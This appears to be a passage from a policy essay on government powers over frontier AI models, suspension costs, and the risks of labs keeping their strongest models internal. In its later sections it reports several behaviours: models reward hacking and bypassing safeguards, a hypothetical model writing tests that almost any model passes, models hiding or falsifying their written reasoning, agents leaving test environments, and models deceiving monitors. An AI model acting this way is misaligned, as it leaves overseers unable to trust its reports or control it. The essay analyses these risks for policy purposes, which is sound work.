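Days before the directive, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, and that the process should protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to create such a process, with clear standards, if the government wanted to allow or block frontier models.

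### What the interruption cost

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said how much it lost in sales when it announced its model's return or release. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If the suspension had cost it a tenth of that daily revenue for 18 days, it would have lost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The true loss could be much smaller because customers could switch to older Claude models, or larger if some moved permanently to a competitor.

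The lost time mattered as well, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models in their first six months, and 18 days is about a tenth of that. OpenAI's public release came 13 days after its limited preview, so it lost less time than Anthropic. It also avoided withdrawing a product that customers were already using.

Anthropic also had more at stake because it was preparing to go public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and Bove noted that the risk of the government switching off its models could obstruct the share sale. Anthropic still published its prospectus in October.

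When Fable returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Businesses had to reconsider their contracts. Spencer Fane's lawyers explained that suppliers often give credits for short outages, and customers may be able to end a contract after a long one, but an 18-day suspension falls between the two. They advised customers to require a plan for switching to another model. Such plans make it easier for customers to leave, which weakens a commercial advantage of running a popular platform.

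The effect abroad was also political. Nolan quotes British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before it went offline. Two French politicians, Édouard Philippe and Bruno Retailleau, warned that other countries could "unplug" a nation that depended on their technology. An open-weight model has an advantage for customers with this concern, even over a better hosted model, because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy.

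### What governments can do in December 2026

The US administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government would share the threshold for covered models only with developers and researchers it considered appropriate.

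This secrecy has a security purpose, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help people build or hide dangerous models. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on how a company applies or how officials select trusted partners. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so big companies could prepare for rules that smaller competitors had not seen.

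The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which test models before or soon after release.

The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to treat it as compulsory. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. He also said the bureau could send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic without the review by other departments that a licence application normally receives.

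| Power | Who decides | What it allows | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The NSA director decides which models it covers | Government testing and a role in choosing early users | The executive order, but not the framework or threshold |
| US export control letter | The Commerce Department | An immediate licence requirement for foreign users of a named model | Often nothing, unless someone releases the letter |
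| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Evaluation, fines and limits on market access | The law and the duties it places on developers |

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more formal powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion.

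A restriction on the EU market would be easier to apply than Lutnick's directive, because companies can estimate a customer's location much more easily than their nationality. Developers can also read the law before they release a model. But neither the Commission nor the US government can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so both have much more control over Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol than over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

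## Is it safer to keep the strongest models inside the company?

A company can avoid choosing which outsiders get a model by keeping it for its own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their company could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

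The public has seen a little of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

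The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how widely employees share these doubts. But Anthropic had confirmed in August that it was using a stronger model than any it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for programming, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell, so a company may keep a model internal for reasons other than danger.

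### What withholding prevents

Keeping a model inside the company stops outsiders from jailbreaking it, because they can't send it requests. It also stops competitors from collecting the model's answers for distillation, as Moonshot did with Fable 5. Competitors may still learn something from a published proof or a finished product, but far too little to copy the model. The developer also avoids burdening honest customers with false alarms and identity checks.

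Internal use also closes the outside routes open to an intruder, such as the vendor through which unauthorised people got into Mythos.

However, this protection against misuse lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model. About seven months after the Glasswing announcement, anyone could download a model that roughly matched Mythos 5. Keeping the strongest models inside the company might have lengthened that period, since Moonshot would have had no Fable answers to learn from, but it could not have stopped other companies' own research.

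### The dangers that remain inside

The weights of an internal model are still on the company's computers, where a thief could copy them. They may be an especially attractive target because the thief can't get the same abilities anywhere else.

Employees can also misuse the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies may configure internal models differently from public ones, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. An employee might therefore use a model that has fewer safeguards and access to the company's most sensitive systems. The company can log what its staff do, but it has to guard against the people who control the logs too. Internal monitoring may not help if senior managers approve the misuse.

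The model itself could also cause harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by their use for privileged tasks, meaning those that materially shape a developer's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research.

Suppose a company asks its strongest model to write the tests for the next model. The strongest model learned in earlier training to get high scores by taking shortcuts, so it writes a test that almost any model will pass. The staff see a good result and give the next model more freedom. The flaw in the older model has affected how the company treats the new one, even though no customer used the older model.

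Mills gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but her sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

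Anthropic warned investors about the same danger. In its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, it said that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The company also warned that it might become less able to measure how well its models follow its intentions. It was relying heavily on Model 2, but was already less confident in its assessment of that model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability.

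According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), both companies have disclosed that AI agents left their test environments. A model with no customers can therefore still affect outside systems.

Reducing these dangers requires limits on internal work as well as on sales. OpenAI, for example, paused some work on Astra in August. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that month that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

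### What everyone else loses

If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, defenders get no head start from it. In the earlier example with 10,000 flaws, partners fixed 1,000 a month for six months, which left 4,000 open. If the company had shared the model with nobody and hadn't searched for flaws itself, all 10,000 would still be open when attackers got a comparable model.

The company can reduce this loss by searching other people's software and reporting what it finds, as Anthropic did with open-source projects. If this led to 300 repairs a month, defenders would need 20 months to make the same 6,000 repairs. Internal use could be better for defence if it kept attackers from getting a comparable model for that long, but the record of 2026 gives little reason to expect such a delay.

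Outsiders also can't test an internal model without an invitation, whereas Amazon's researchers found their bypass after Fable 5 went on sale. Companies do sometimes invite outsiders in. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on how it builds models. Such a review can cover information that no customer sees, but the company decides whether it happens.

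The public may not even know that the model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that outsiders get information about internal models only when companies choose to disclose it. A bank can't prepare for attacks that use a new ability if it doesn't know that any model has it. Outsiders also can't object to the rules for a model they have never heard of, and public criticism can lead a company to correct its mistakes, as when Anthropic replaced Fable's hidden limits with visible ones.

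OpenAI has long argued that releasing models step by step also lets a developer learn from real use. Customers ask for things that testers did not think of, and attackers find weaknesses while the model is still too limited to do much damage. A company that kept several generations internal and then released the latest would be testing its public safeguards against real attackers for the first time with a much more dangerous model.

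These lessons are most useful for problems that get gradually worse, such as jailbreaks and false alarms. They help less with a model that can deceive the people monitoring it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick us, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Developers might not be able to tell from their experience with a weaker model that this point was near, and they might not be able to recover from their first mistake after passing it.

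### When would secrecy pay better than sales?

An unreleased model earns nothing directly, but it can help a company develop its next model and products sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human oversight (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping*, 2026).

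Anthropic also reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025 (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*), but that doesn't mean its models improve eight times as fast. Most of the METR staff who worked on the 11-week review thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it was much less certain about the cause.

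At twice its old rate, a company makes 12 months' worth of progress in six months. If AI supplies 80% of the extra six months' worth, the company would have made only 7.2 months' worth without it. That difference of 4.8 months is a large advantage in a market where a model may lead for only half a year.

Anthropic calls the end point of this process "closing the loop", when Claude could build and train its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop.

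None of this requires secrecy, because a company can use a model for research and sell it too. METR's estimate covers AI's overall contribution, so it does not show how much Anthropic gained from models it kept internal. Secrecy pays only if selling the model would take something away from the company. Selling uses chips that could do research, and it lets competitors copy the model or use it to speed up their own work. Internal use alone is more profitable when:

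value of research done with the freed chips + value of the lead kept > profit from selling the model

Suppose a company could make $6 billion in profit by selling a model, releasing its next model a month earlier would be worth $2 billion, and keeping the current model secret would preserve a lead worth another $2 billion. These figures are invented to illustrate that the choice depends on how useful the model is for research.

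| How much sooner the freed chips bring the next model | Value of the research | Value of the lead kept | Total | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | Sell the model |
| Two months | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | Either |
| Three months | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Keep it internal |

As models get better at research, running them on the same chips brings the next model forward by more months, which strengthens the commercial case for secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) warned that AI companies might increasingly reduce external releases to gain a competitive advantage. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. That fear is usually about releasing a model too early, but profit could also lead a company to keep a dangerous model in-house and use it as much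 as possible.

So far neither company has stopped selling new models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. One likely reason is that research costs so much. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, and the company needs customers to help pay for them. It could keep its strongest model in-house and sell older ones, but most of its revenue comes from its newest models. It would lose much less revenue by withholding its strongest model if competitors did the same, because customers would have nothing better to switch to.

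A company could also sell products that rely on the secret model without giving customers access to it. According to Mills, some people see such products for business, science and mathematics as a solution. This would extend output-only access from security scans to many other kinds of work. It would bring in revenue and make distillation harder, but it would not reduce the dangers of using the model inside the company.

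An internal-only policy may not slow the development of more dangerous models either. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, if other leading companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally. The employees who want to stop training are trying to prevent such a race, but a ban on releases alone would let it continue out of public view.

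### What must companies report?

Some existing regulations touch on internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but developers have no standard procedure for reporting on their internal models. The paper argues that developers should be required to report specific information about these models.

Several of the powers that governments used or gained in 2026 work best when a company wants to release a model. The European Commission's power to restrict market access gives it little leverage over a company that doesn't plan to sell the model. Under the voluntary US framework, the government gets access just before a model is released to trusted partners. An internal model never reaches that stage, although its developer can still ask for an assessment.

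*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares this with drug regulation. A pharmaceutical company has to give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, so the regulator can see the work while the risks are least understood. But a drug trial has a clear beginning, whereas an AI company may train many exploratory models and abandon most of them. A rule covering every model would produce a lot of paperwork about harmless experiments.

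The definition based on privileged tasks gives a more practical trigger for reporting. A company would have to report once it used a model to write training data, test other models or maintain important systems. Regulators would then need to know how much stronger the model is than the public version, which systems it can change, who can use it and whether it has exceeded its instructions. The company could give regulators the most sensitive details in confidence, since a public description of its defences would help thieves.

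Regulators would also need a way to check the answers. METR's review suggests that outsiders can do this without a public release. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a commitment to let evaluators work inside the company, but he also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down developing its strongest models unless the rest of the industry does. Evaluators could find an internal model too dangerous to keep using, but without legal backing they could not make the company stop.
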